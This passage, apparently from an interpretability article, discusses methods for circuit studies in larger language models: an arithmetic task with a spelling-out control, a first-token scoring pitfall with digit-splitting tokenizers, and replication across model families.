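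Claims about larger models need experiments on those models. Arithmetic is the most useful of the six tasks for such experiments, partly because it allows a good control. Kisako and colleagues gave models expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3" and asked them either to calculate the answer or to spell the expression out in words. The circuits for these two instructions differed, but the circuits for calculating with digits and with number words were similar. A component that matters for calculating but not for spelling out is therefore more likely to be involved in arithmetic than in reading numbers.

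They scored only the first token of each answer, which is a problem for tokenizers that split numbers into digits. If the answer is 18, a model with such a tokenizer gets credit for "1". Researchers should check the tokenizer first, then repeat the experiment in a second model family. If the behaviour of interest isn't arithmetic, they can trace a few individual prompts to form a hypothesis, then build a dataset to test it. The claim should name the models tested, because eight billion parameters is large for a circuit study but small next to the leading commercial models, and the results for GPT-2 and Qwen show how much can change between two models on the same task.
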